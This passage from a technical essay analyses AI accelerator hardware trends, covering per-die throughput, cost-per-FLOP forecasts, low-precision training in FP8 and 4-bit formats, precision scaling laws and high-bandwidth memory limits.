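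Some of the recent growth comes from using more silicon. Each die in a B200 reaches 1,125 TFLOP/s, only 14% more than an H100, so nearly all of that generation's gain in 16-bit arithmetic came from the second die. Dally says both dies are as large as possible, meaning manufacturing equipment cannot print bigger ones. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* confirms that Rubin also has two. Per die, throughput has grown 16-fold since the V100, doubling every 2.25 years. Counting per die matters for a forecast in dollars because a second die costs money too. However, two dies need not cost more than one large die of the same total area, and Google says splitting Ironwood in two made it cheaper to manufacture.

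Measured speeds have roughly followed peak speeds. TPU v4's peak is 2.2 times TPU v3's, and Google found it 2.1 times as fast in practice. Better software has sometimes added further gains. Dally's 2023 slides show that software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a set of standard training tests, while the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been at first. If both maximums come from the same test, the new chip contributed a factor of 2.7, slightly less than the 3.2-fold difference in peaks. But engineers spend years tuning software for these tests, and a large training run may not benefit as much. Memory bandwidth also limits the speed any chip reaches in practice.

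### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally's 1,000-fold gain in the speed of running trained models amounts to a doubling every year for ten years, much faster than any rate above. His series begins in 2012 with NVIDIA's K20X, which performed 3.94 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. It ends with the H100, which performed 4,000 trillion a second in 8-bit arithmetic while skipping zeros.

To get a figure for 16-bit training, the H100's speed has to come down:

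- Without skipping zeros: 4,000 ÷ 2 = 2,000 trillion
- In 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic: 2,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 trillion
- Gain over the K20X: 1,000 ÷ 3.94 ≈ 250-fold

This is still a doubling every 1.25 years, but it includes both the introduction of matrix circuits and the move from 32 to 16 bits. A lab that trained in 8 bits would recover one of the two factors of two.

By November 2024 Dally had extended the series to the B200, which brought the gain to 5,000-fold in 12 years. He raised the factor for number formats from 16 to 32 and the factor for smaller transistors from 2.5 to 3, and he added a factor of 2 for the larger silicon area. The factor for complex instructions, which include the matrix instructions, stayed at 12.5, so by his accounting they contributed nothing to the last fivefold gain. This fits the view that a specialised circuit brings one large improvement, and it leaves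 future growth dependent on the other factors.

The newest chips also cost more to run and to buy. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so the newest chip in his series draws about four times as much power as the first. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did. At a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, it is about 106 times as fast, so it delivers 19 times as much throughput per dollar. Over nine years, throughput per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 1.39-fold a year. A cost forecast based on Dally's rate would have overstated how fast compute was getting cheaper by a factor of two.

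### What was on sale when each forecast appeared

The jump to matrix circuits came before all the forecasts, though forecasters could not have known about chips that NVIDIA had not yet announced. The last column of the table shows how much faster Rubin is in dense 16-bit arithmetic than the best NVIDIA chip at the time of each forecast.

| Forecast | Date | Best NVIDIA chip on sale | Later gain, to Rubin |
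|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | July 2018 | V100 | 32× |
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff | 2019 | V100 | 32× |
| Thompson and colleagues | 2020 | A100 | 13× |
| Cotra | 2020 | A100 | 13× |
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | A100 | 13× |
| Epoch AI, Heim | 2023 | H100 | 4× |

Missing the jump affected some forecasts more than others. Carey took the slower of his two price trends from 32-bit arithmetic, but he based one estimate of AlphaGo Zero's cost on the rental price of TPUs, which already had matrix circuits, so that estimate needs no correction. Cotra also counted the jump, because she started from the V100's 125 TFLOP/s. Fuchs and Wentzlaff did not, because their sample of GPUs ended with the P100's generation.

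Lohn and Musser used the least of the evidence available to them, although they had the most. At the MLSys conference in April 2021, nine months before their report, Dally had presented figures of 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 in dense 16-bit arithmetic and a 317-fold gain in inference speed over eight years. At the rental prices they quoted, the A100 offered 2.1 times as much 16-bit throughput per dollar as the V100, whereas they had found a gain of 5%. They could not have used the H100, which was not yet on the chart Dally showed in a March 2022 talk for the ACM, a computing society.

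The 2023 forecasts needed the least correction. Epoch AI assumed computation per dollar would grow 1.3-fold a year, and comparing the P100 with the GB300 gives 1.39-fold a year.

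## Training in 16, 8 and 4 bits

NVIDIA now advertises much higher speeds for numbers shorter than 16 bits. The H100's generation added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic to the matrix circuits, and Blackwell added 4-bit. A lab benefits only if its model still learns at the lower precision and the rest of the training run is fast enough not to hold back the arithmetic.

### Number formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa selects a position between that power and the next:

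value = ± (1 + mantissa) × 2ᵉ

E4M3 is an 8-bit format with 1 sign bit, 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. It stores 20 as 1.25 × 2⁴. The sign bit is 0. The exponent bits are 1011, or 11 in decimal, because the format adds 7 to every exponent to avoid storing negative ones. The mantissa bits are 010, or two eighths. The next number up is 1.375 × 2⁴ = 22, so a chip has to round 21 to 20 or 22.

Extra exponent bits widen the range of a format, and each extra mantissa bit halves the gaps between neighbouring numbers.

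| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

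BF16 and FP16 both take 16 bits, but BF16 has the range of FP32 and FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16. NVIDIA's TF32 has the range of BF16 and the precision of FP16. According to the format tables in *Unit Scaling* (2023), it has 8 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, so with the sign bit it takes 19 bits, not the 32 its name suggests.

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed the two 8-bit formats in the table. It recommended E4M3 for weights and for activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next), and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. It also dropped E4M3's codes for infinity, which raised the format's largest value from 240 to 448.

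FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign.

### Why shorter numbers cost less

A circuit multiplies two mantissas much as a person does long multiplication, with one small product for every pair of digits. FP32 has 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so it needs 24 × 24 = 576 of these products. FP16 needs 121, BF16 64, E4M3 16 and FP4 only 4. The multiplier's size and energy use therefore fall much faster than the number of bits in the format.

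Other parts of the circuit shrink less. Before adding two floating-point numbers, the chip has to line up their exponents, and it keeps the running total in a longer format. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) put FP8 multiply-add units at 50% to 180% less efficient than units for 8-bit integers, depending on the size of the running total. This overhead is probably one reason peak speeds tend to only double with each halving of the bits, even though the multiplier alone would allow a much larger gain.

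Numbers stored in fewer bits also take less time to move. The weights of a 12-billion-parameter model take up 24 GB in 16 bits and 12 GB in 8, so a chip limited by memory bandwidth can read the 8-bit version in half the time.

### Gradients that round to zero

A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. Many gradients are tiny, and FP16 turns any number well below 6 × 10⁻⁸ into zero. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, showed how to train in FP16 anyway. Their first remedy, loss scaling, multiplies the error (the "loss") by a constant before the backward pass. Every gradient is proportional to the loss, so all of them grow by the same factor. With a factor of 8:

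- True gradient: 2⁻²⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸
- Stored in FP16 without scaling: 0, because the smallest positive value is 2⁻²⁴
- Gradient after multiplying the loss by 8: 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which FP16 can store exactly
- After converting to FP32 and dividing by 8: 2⁻²⁶ again

Their object-detection network diverged in FP16 without loss scaling, but with a factor of 8 it scored 77.1%, against 76.9% in FP32. A language model needed a factor of 128. In a worked example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the gradients in the network's first layer become zero without scaling, 35.9% still do with a factor of 65,536, and it takes a factor of 2²⁸ to keep them all nonzero. The size of the factor is limited because the largest scaled gradients must stay below 65,504. BF16 doesn't need loss scaling because it has the same exponent range as FP32.

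Weights can fail to change even when the gradients don't round to zero. Suppose a weight equals 1 and each training step should add 0.0001. The next FP16 number after 1 is about 1.001, so the chip rounds 1.0001 back to 1. After 10,000 steps the weight is still 1, while an FP32 copy would have reached 2. Narang and his co-authors therefore kept "master" weights in FP32, updated those, and made a fresh 16-bit copy for each pass through the network. When they updated 16-bit weights directly in a Mandarin speech model, its accuracy was 80% lower than the FP32 version's.

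Long sums have the same problem. A running total that starts at zero and increases by 1 at each step stops at 2,048 in FP16, because the format cannot represent 2,049. Each output of a matrix product can be the sum of thousands of terms, so tensor cores can multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the total in FP32.

The Chinese company DeepSeek found that its H800s, a version of the H100, kept only about 14 bits of the running total when the inputs were 8-bit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a maximum error of nearly 2% in a test that summed 4,096 products. DeepSeek's engineers fixed this by moving the partial sum into ordinary FP32 circuits after every 128 products.

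### Sharing a scale within a block

In 8 bits, and especially in 4, no single scaling factor suits all the numbers in a model. Engineers divide each matrix into blocks and store a separate scale for each block, usually chosen so that the block's largest number lands on the format's largest value. Four numbers in FP4 show how this works:

- Original numbers: 0.6, 0.29, −0.1 and 0.02
- Scale: 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1
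- Numbers divided by the scale: 6, 2.9, −1 and 0.2
- Rounded to FP4: 6, 3, −1 and 0
- Multiplied by the scale again: 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and 0

If the same block also contained a 6, the scale would be 1, and the four numbers would be rounded to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Smaller blocks reduce how many numbers each such outlier affects, but they require more scales.

DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. The 4-bit formats use smaller blocks. MXFP4, an industry standard, has one scale for every 32 numbers, and that scale must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one scale for every 16 numbers and stores it in E4M3, so the scale can match the block's largest number more closely. NVFP4's block scales add half a bit to each number, and the format also stores one FP32 scale for the whole matrix.

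### Experiments in 16 and 8 bits

Narang and colleagues compared mixed precision with FP32 on image recognition, speech, translation and other tasks. On six image-recognition networks, the accuracy of the two methods differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Their largest speech model had 215 million parameters, but the method also worked for much larger models like GPT-3.

Micikevicius, who had also worked on the 2017 study, and his colleagues at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel then tested 8-bit (FP8) training on language models with 126 million to 175 billion parameters. They reported perplexity, a measure of prediction error whose logarithm is the loss. At 175 billion parameters, perplexity was 6.68 in FP8 and 6.65 in 16 bits, which made the FP8 loss 0.24% higher. The gaps for the smaller models were about 0.2%. The 175-billion-parameter results were compared three-quarters of the way through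 training because the 16-bit run had not finished. The study simulated 8-bit arithmetic by rounding numbers to FP8 and multiplying them in 16 bits, so it could measure accuracy but not speed.

DeepSeek used real 8-bit multiplication. Its engineers first trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a BF16 run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists the models at 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. DeepSeek kept the attention operation, the embeddings, the output layer and the master weights in higher-precision formats. The block scales let it use E4M3 even for gradients.

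According to the same paper, no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3, although NVIDIA's software had supported it for some time. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own low-level code if the earlier methods had been stable enough to save money. Companies that publish less may have adopted FP8 sooner, but in public, training practice trailed the H100's 8-bit circuits by two years.

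### Experiments in 4 bits

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the first public 4-bit run on trillions of tokens. Block scaling alone was not enough, so the researchers added four measures:

- They kept about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, in BF16. Training diverged when every linear layer used FP4.
- They rounded gradients at random. A 0.1 became 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which is right on average, whereas ordinary rounding would always give 0.
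- They mixed the numbers in groups of 16 with a random Hadamard transform, a set of additions and subtractions that spreads an outlier over the whole group.
- They scaled weights in 16 × 16 squares, so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded weights.

Removing any one of these made a 12-billion-parameter model learn less well. With all of them, the model's loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit run's for most of the 10 trillion training tokens and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 62.58%, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit run. It did worse on code, averaging 56.67% against 59.52%, though NVIDIA suspected that part of this gap was noise.

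Results improved in 2026. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final gap to BF16 was under 1.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion, of which only 3 billion are used for each token. The high-precision layers were still necessary, because the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests were unreliable. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports smaller experiments in which the gap was 0.94% with NVIDIA's 2025 method and 0.59% with an added correction for outliers.

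By far the largest public test of 4-bit training is an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The usual formula gives 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 21 times GPT-3's compute but little more than 1% of Grok 4's.

A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each on another 74 billion in BF16. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss. This comparison is weaker than the others because each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, so any lasting harm from that would affect both the copies and the 4-bit model.

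Nemotron 3 Ultra also diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, a change it had made to save time. Small contributions vanished from the sum, and going back to FP32 fixed the problem. The second divergence came at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching the whole model to BF16 did not help, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not sustaining the divergence, but NVIDIA never found the cause. The company lowered the learning rate early and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

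| Experiment | Format | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the comparison run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micikevicius and colleagues | FP8, simulated | 175 billion | Not stated | 0.24% (16-bit) |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | FP8 | 16 and 230 billion | About 1 trillion | Under 0.25% (BF16) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Just over 1.5% at the end (FP8) |
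| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% (BF16) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% (BF16) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% (BF16 copies) |

All of the 4-bit runs in the table kept attention in a higher-precision format. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes an attempt to lower the precision of part of it. Training became unstable after about 0.1 billion tokens when the attention probabilities were in MXFP4, but was still stable at 55.5 billion when they were in FP8. Even the retained FP8 version had a higher validation loss than BF16 (2.39 compared with 2.30).

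### Advertised and measured speed

NVIDIA lists 4-bit matrix multiplication as four times as fast as BF16 on its GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. These figures apply only to the multiplication. If multiplication takes 80% of the time in a BF16 run, making it four times as fast makes the whole run only 2.5 times as fast.

The accuracy experiments provide little evidence about speed. Narang and colleagues measured speedups of two to six times on single operations and left measurements of whole training runs to future work. DeepSeek wrote that FP8 "theoretically doubles" the speed of its matrix multiplications. NVIDIA's 2025 study covered the training method and did not address running time.

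In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) timed the whole training process on an 8-billion-parameter model. He compared BF16 with NVIDIA's 4-bit software and with his own code.

| Version | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Final loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | – |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| The same, with the last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
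| MXFP4, Hu's code | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% |

With the standard software, the speedup was less than 1.5 times instead of the nominal four. Before each multiplication, the chip has to find the largest number in every block, calculate the scales, round and pack the numbers, and arrange them by row for one product and by column for another. When separate programs do these steps, they repeatedly write 16-bit numbers to memory and read them back. Hu merged the steps, and his fastest version reached 37,900 tokens per second, twice the speed of BF16.

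In the hardware equation, a shorter format raises peak throughput and lowers utilisation. Hu's MXFP4 version ran at a rate equal to 86% of the chip's BF16 peak, which puts the BF16 run at about 44%. The 4-bit peak is at least four times the BF16 peak, so the MXFP4 version reached no more than 22% of it. A forecaster who used the 4-bit peak but left utilisation at 44% would overestimate the compute by a factor of two.

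A faster run that learns less from each token also needs more tokens. NVIDIA's 2025 study allows a rough estimate of how many. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4 had a loss about one percentage point further above BF16 than the same model in NVFP4, and needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model. At that rate, closing Hu's 2.11% gap would take 1.9 times as many tokens, which would cancel nearly all of the 1.98-fold speed-up. With NVIDIA's software, reaching the same loss would take slightly longer than in BF16, but training would be 10% faster than BF16 if the last four blocks stayed in BF16.

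This calculation probably overstates how many extra tokens Hu's runs would need to close the gap, because they lasted only up to 160 billion tokens and loss falls faster early in training. Closing Nemotron 3 Ultra's 0.4% gap would take only about 13% more tokens. Labs can also reduce the gap by switching to BF16 for the last part of a run, as NVIDIA found. Still, the net gain from 4-bit training so far looks closer to 1.3-fold than to fourfold.

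Chips without 4-bit circuits can still gain some of the benefit of 4-bit formats. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes training a 671-billion-parameter model on chips of the H100's generation, which have no such circuits. Activations were stored and sent in 4 bits but multiplied in 8 bits. This saved memory and sped up training, and the model learned about as well as in FP8. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), however, lists unpacking 4-bit weights among the main sources of overhead in running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on an older AMD accelerator.

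Lower precision speeds up running a finished model more than training one, since running it needs no gradients. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a 2.43-fold speed-up over BF16 for one of NVIDIA's 2026 models, also well short of fourfold.

### A scaling law for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to calculate how many bits are worth having. They trained 465 small language models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, in formats from 3 to 16 bits. Their results fit the idea that a model trained in fewer bits behaves like a smaller model. If N is the real number of parameters and P the number of bits, the effective number is

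N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The factor is cubed because weights, activations and attention each contribute one. The usual scaling law then predicts the loss from N_eff and the number of training tokens D.

Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bits, so a run costs (6 ÷ 16) × N × D × P. Fewer bits make each parameter cheaper and also less effective, and the best choice minimises P divided by the effective share of the parameters. They found that the best precision was 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. A γ of about 3.9 puts the minimum at 7.5 bits and gives these values:

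| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Cost of reaching the same loss (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.9 |

By this law, moving from 16 to 8 bits saves 28%, going down to 4 loses most of that saving, and 2 bits requires nearly twice as much as 16. Kumar and his co-authors warned that the race to shorter formats might have to stop before going below 4 bits.

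The researchers fitted the law to integer formats and rounded numbers only in the forward pass, so it does not cover gradients rounded to low precision. They also tested it on floating-point models with up to about 1.7 billion parameters, and the best precision was again near 7 or 8 bits. They noted that halving the bits usually gains less than a factor of two in practice, and that changes to a model's design can make up much of the loss from low precision.

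Later work has kept the form of the law more often than its numbers. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the law fitted poorly for floating-point formats with few bits. It also found that, past a certain amount of training data, more data makes a low-precision model worse, though smaller blocks and more bits raise that amount. *QuEST* (2025) describes a better rounding method that trained models stably with 1-bit weights and activations and moved the best trade-off to about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses an effective parameter count, but only for weights. The best number of bits therefore depends on the training method, and it has fallen as methods improved. There is little theory yet to predict where it will settle, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) calls the understanding of low-precision scaling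 "predominantly empirical".

### How many halvings remain

Training has now used three of the five possible halvings from 32 bits. When Lohn and Musser wrote in 2022 that lower precision was close to its limits, labs were training in 16 bits. Researchers have since shown that two further halvings work, so that judgment was premature, though it looks better today. A lab that already trains in 8 bits has one halving left with a tested method, worth at most a factor of two and probably much less after accounting for the extra tokens needed. Small experiments such as QuEST have gone below 4 bits, but even there 4 bits gave the best trade-off.

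If compute grows 5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, costs rise 3.4-fold a year. Doubling computation per dollar would then keep costs from reaching any fixed limit for only about seven more months. Halving precision three times, from 32 bits to 4, would add 21 months if each halving delivered the full nominal doubling.

### Whether an 8-bit operation should count in full

The standard count of training compute treats an 8-bit operation like a 16-bit one, while the compute formula of Kumar and colleagues counts it as half. Weighting by bits gives a rough idea of how much hardware a run occupied. The standard count is closer for estimating how much a model could have learned, because by NVIDIA's conversion, about 8% more tokens would make up for 8-bit training's loss gap of 0.25%. An 8-bit operation then counts as 0.93 of a 16-bit one. By the same method, a 4-bit operation counts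 as 0.88 with the loss gap of Nemotron 3 Ultra and 0.63 with the 1.5% gap of NVIDIA's 2025 run.

The standard count of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adjusting for the loss gap lowers it to 5.8 × 10²⁴. Weighting each operation by its number of bits would lower it to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ if every operation had used 4 bits.

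## High-bandwidth memory and the supply of data to the chip

Hu's 4-bit training runs lost much of their advertised speed to moving numbers in and out of memory, and every accelerator has this problem to some degree. The processor can hold only tens of megabytes of data, while a large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. The weights are therefore stored in separate memory chips, and the processor fetches them as needed. If they arrive too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle and utilisation falls.

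### The roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, used it to set an upper limit on a program's speed:

achieved FLOP/s ≤ the smaller of peak throughput and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. The ridge point is the intensity, in operations per byte, at which the two limits meet, and it equals peak throughput ÷ bandwidth. A program with a lower intensity is memory-bound, so a chip with a higher peak but the same memory runs it no faster. Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD processors with the same bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak throughput, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program that performed one operation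 per byte ran no faster on the newer one.

NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* applies the rule to the V100, whose ridge point is 139 FLOP per byte (125 TFLOP/s ÷ 900 GB/s). A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 134 MB of 16-bit weights. The chip must read the weights and inputs and write the outputs.

| Tokens processed together | FLOP per byte | Time for arithmetic at peak | Time to move the data | Highest possible speed |
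|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 8.8 ms | 0.45 ms | 125 TFLOP/s |
| 128 | 124 | 0.137 ms | 0.154 ms | 112 TFLOP/s |
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 ms | 0.149 ms | 0.9 TFLOP/s |

In the largest multiplication, the arithmetic takes 20 times as long as the data transfers, so memory doesn't limit the speed. With 128 tokens, memory is slightly too slow to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. With one token, the circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, because fetching the weights takes as long for one token as for thousands. In 16-bit arithmetic, the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens, as long as that number is small compared with the width of the layer.

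### How high-bandwidth memory works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies connected by vertical wires that run through the silicon. The stacks sit beside the processor in the same package, usually on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them and the processor. Because these wires are short and fine, each stack can have 1,024 data connections, or 2,048 in the newest generation, HBM4. If each connection carries 8 gigabits (1 gigabyte) a second, an HBM4 stack delivers 2,048 GB/s.

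*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a somewhat slower HBM4 stack with a standard DDR5 server memory module. The stack delivers 32 times the bandwidth (1,638 GB/s against 51) and uses about three times the power, though it holds less data. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without HBM by filling their processors with on-chip memory, but language models soon outgrew it, and both companies had to add external memory.

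The table lists NVIDIA's chips as first released. Later versions of the V100 and A100 had twice as much memory, and the later A100 also had about 30% more bandwidth.

| Year | Chip | HBM stacks | Capacity | Bandwidth | Ridge point in 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | V100 | 4 | 16 GB | 0.90 TB/s | 139 FLOP per byte |
| 2020 | A100 | 5 | 40 GB | 1.56 TB/s | 201 |
| 2022 | H100 | 5 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
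| 2024 | B200 | 8 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 281 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 8 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 208 |

From the V100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 21-fold in nine years, doubling every 2.0 years. Rubin has twice as many memory stacks as the V100 and twice as many connections per stack, and each connection is 5.3 times as fast. Memory capacity grew 18-fold, doubling every 2.2 years. Peak 16-bit throughput grew 32-fold, doubling every 1.8 years, so memory nearly kept up.

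NVIDIA has revised Rubin's memory bandwidth twice. An early plan gave up to 13 TB/s, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. NVIDIA raised this to 22 TB/s in January 2026 and later lowered it to 19.2 TB/s. Amir (2026) noticed the reduction in the specifications (*Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*). The eight-GPU version's bandwidth fell further, from 176 to 130 TB/s, or about 16 TB/s per GPU, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, chuanli11 (2026) had calculated that Rubin would have 2.74 times the bandwidth of the GB300. At 19.2 TB/s, it would have 2.4 times.

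Memory bandwidth has fallen further behind arithmetic speed in the shorter number formats. NVIDIA gives Rubin a dense 8-bit peak of 17,500 TFLOP/s, more than four times its 16-bit peak, but 8-bit numbers take half as long to move as 16-bit ones. To keep its circuits busy, Rubin has to process about 210 tokens together in 16-bit arithmetic and about 460 in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, compared with about 140 for the V100. Modal, a cloud-computing company, finds that the highest ridge point among NVIDIA's chips (the number of operations per byte of memory traffic needed to reach peak speed) rose from the A100's generation to the H100's and again to Blackwell.

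### The memory-wall argument

Computer scientists have warned about slow memory for decades. John Ousterhout wrote in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee called the problem the "memory wall". They argued that because processor and memory speeds were growing exponentially at different rates, the gap between them would also grow exponentially, until processor speed hardly affected overall performance.

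Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, updated this argument for AI. They compared server hardware over 20 years:

| Quantity | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | 3.0× | 60,000× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Bandwidth of connections between chips | 1.4× | 30× |

Gholami and colleagues also compared the size of models with the memory available to hold them. Every two years between 2018 and 2022, the largest transformers grew 410-fold while the memory on one GPU doubled. GPT-3's weights alone take up 350 GB in 16 bits, enough to fill 22 of the original V100s, and training also needs space for gradients, master weights and intermediate results. They concluded that the growing gap between compute and bandwidth would soon make larger models very hard to train, because the cost would rise exponentially.

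That prediction has not held for training. If the two rates had continued, peak throughput would have outgrown memory bandwidth about 17-fold between the V100 and Rubin. In 16-bit arithmetic, it outgrew bandwidth only 1.5-fold. Comparing the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic with Rubin in 4-bit, and adjusting for the smaller size of 4-bit numbers, the gap widened 3.3-fold. The 20-year average probably overstates the later gap because it includes one-time jumps in arithmetic throughput, such as the introduction of matrix circuits, that had no equivalent in memory bandwidth.

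Ma and Patterson still expect the gap to widen. They note that the 64-bit throughput of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, but AI training hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic, so that comparison is a poor guide to training speed. Their evidence on capacity is more worrying. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a memory die every three to six years, but quadrupling the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten years.

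### How training avoids the limit

Training suits this hardware because the whole text is available from the start, so a lab can put thousands of tokens through a layer at once, as in the first row of the V100 table, and use each weight thousands of times after fetching it. Larger batches are therefore the simplest way to raise arithmetic intensity, although a lab has to divide each batch among its chips, which leaves fewer tokens per chip.

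The steps between matrix products are harder to speed up. Rescaling a list of numbers takes only a few operations per number, so it is memory-bound at any batch size. Engineers save time by fusing several steps into one program, as Hu did for 4-bit training.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for attention, the operation that compares every token in a text with the others. For 8,192 tokens, one attention unit, or "head", produces a table of 67 million scores, which takes up 134 MB in 16 bits. An unfused program writes the scores to memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights and reads them again for the final multiplication. On a V100 with a typical head 128 numbers wide, the times are:

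- Moving the table four times: 537 MB ÷ 900 GB/s = 0.60 ms
- Matrix arithmetic at peak speed: 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP ÷ 125 TFLOP/s = 0.27 ms
- Moving only the inputs and the final output: 8.4 MB ÷ 900 GB/s = 0.01 ms

The unfused program therefore spends most of its time waiting for data. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks small enough to stay on the chip, so it never writes the whole table to memory. It moves somewhat more than 8.4 MB, because it reads some inputs repeatedly, but much less than 537 MB. In the backward pass it recalculates the scores because that is faster than fetching them from memory.

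Labs also recalculate other intermediate results to save memory. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut the memory needed for those results by up to a factor of five, with 20% more computation. The usual count of 6 FLOP per parameter per token leaves out the repeated work, so a lab that recalculates results appears to have lower utilisation.

Lower precision speeds up memory-bound steps, but each halving of the bits also makes the matrix circuits at least twice as fast, so a matrix product needs at least as many tokens as before to keep them busy. The savings in space are more dependable, because halving the bits lets a chip hold twice as many weights or a larger batch.

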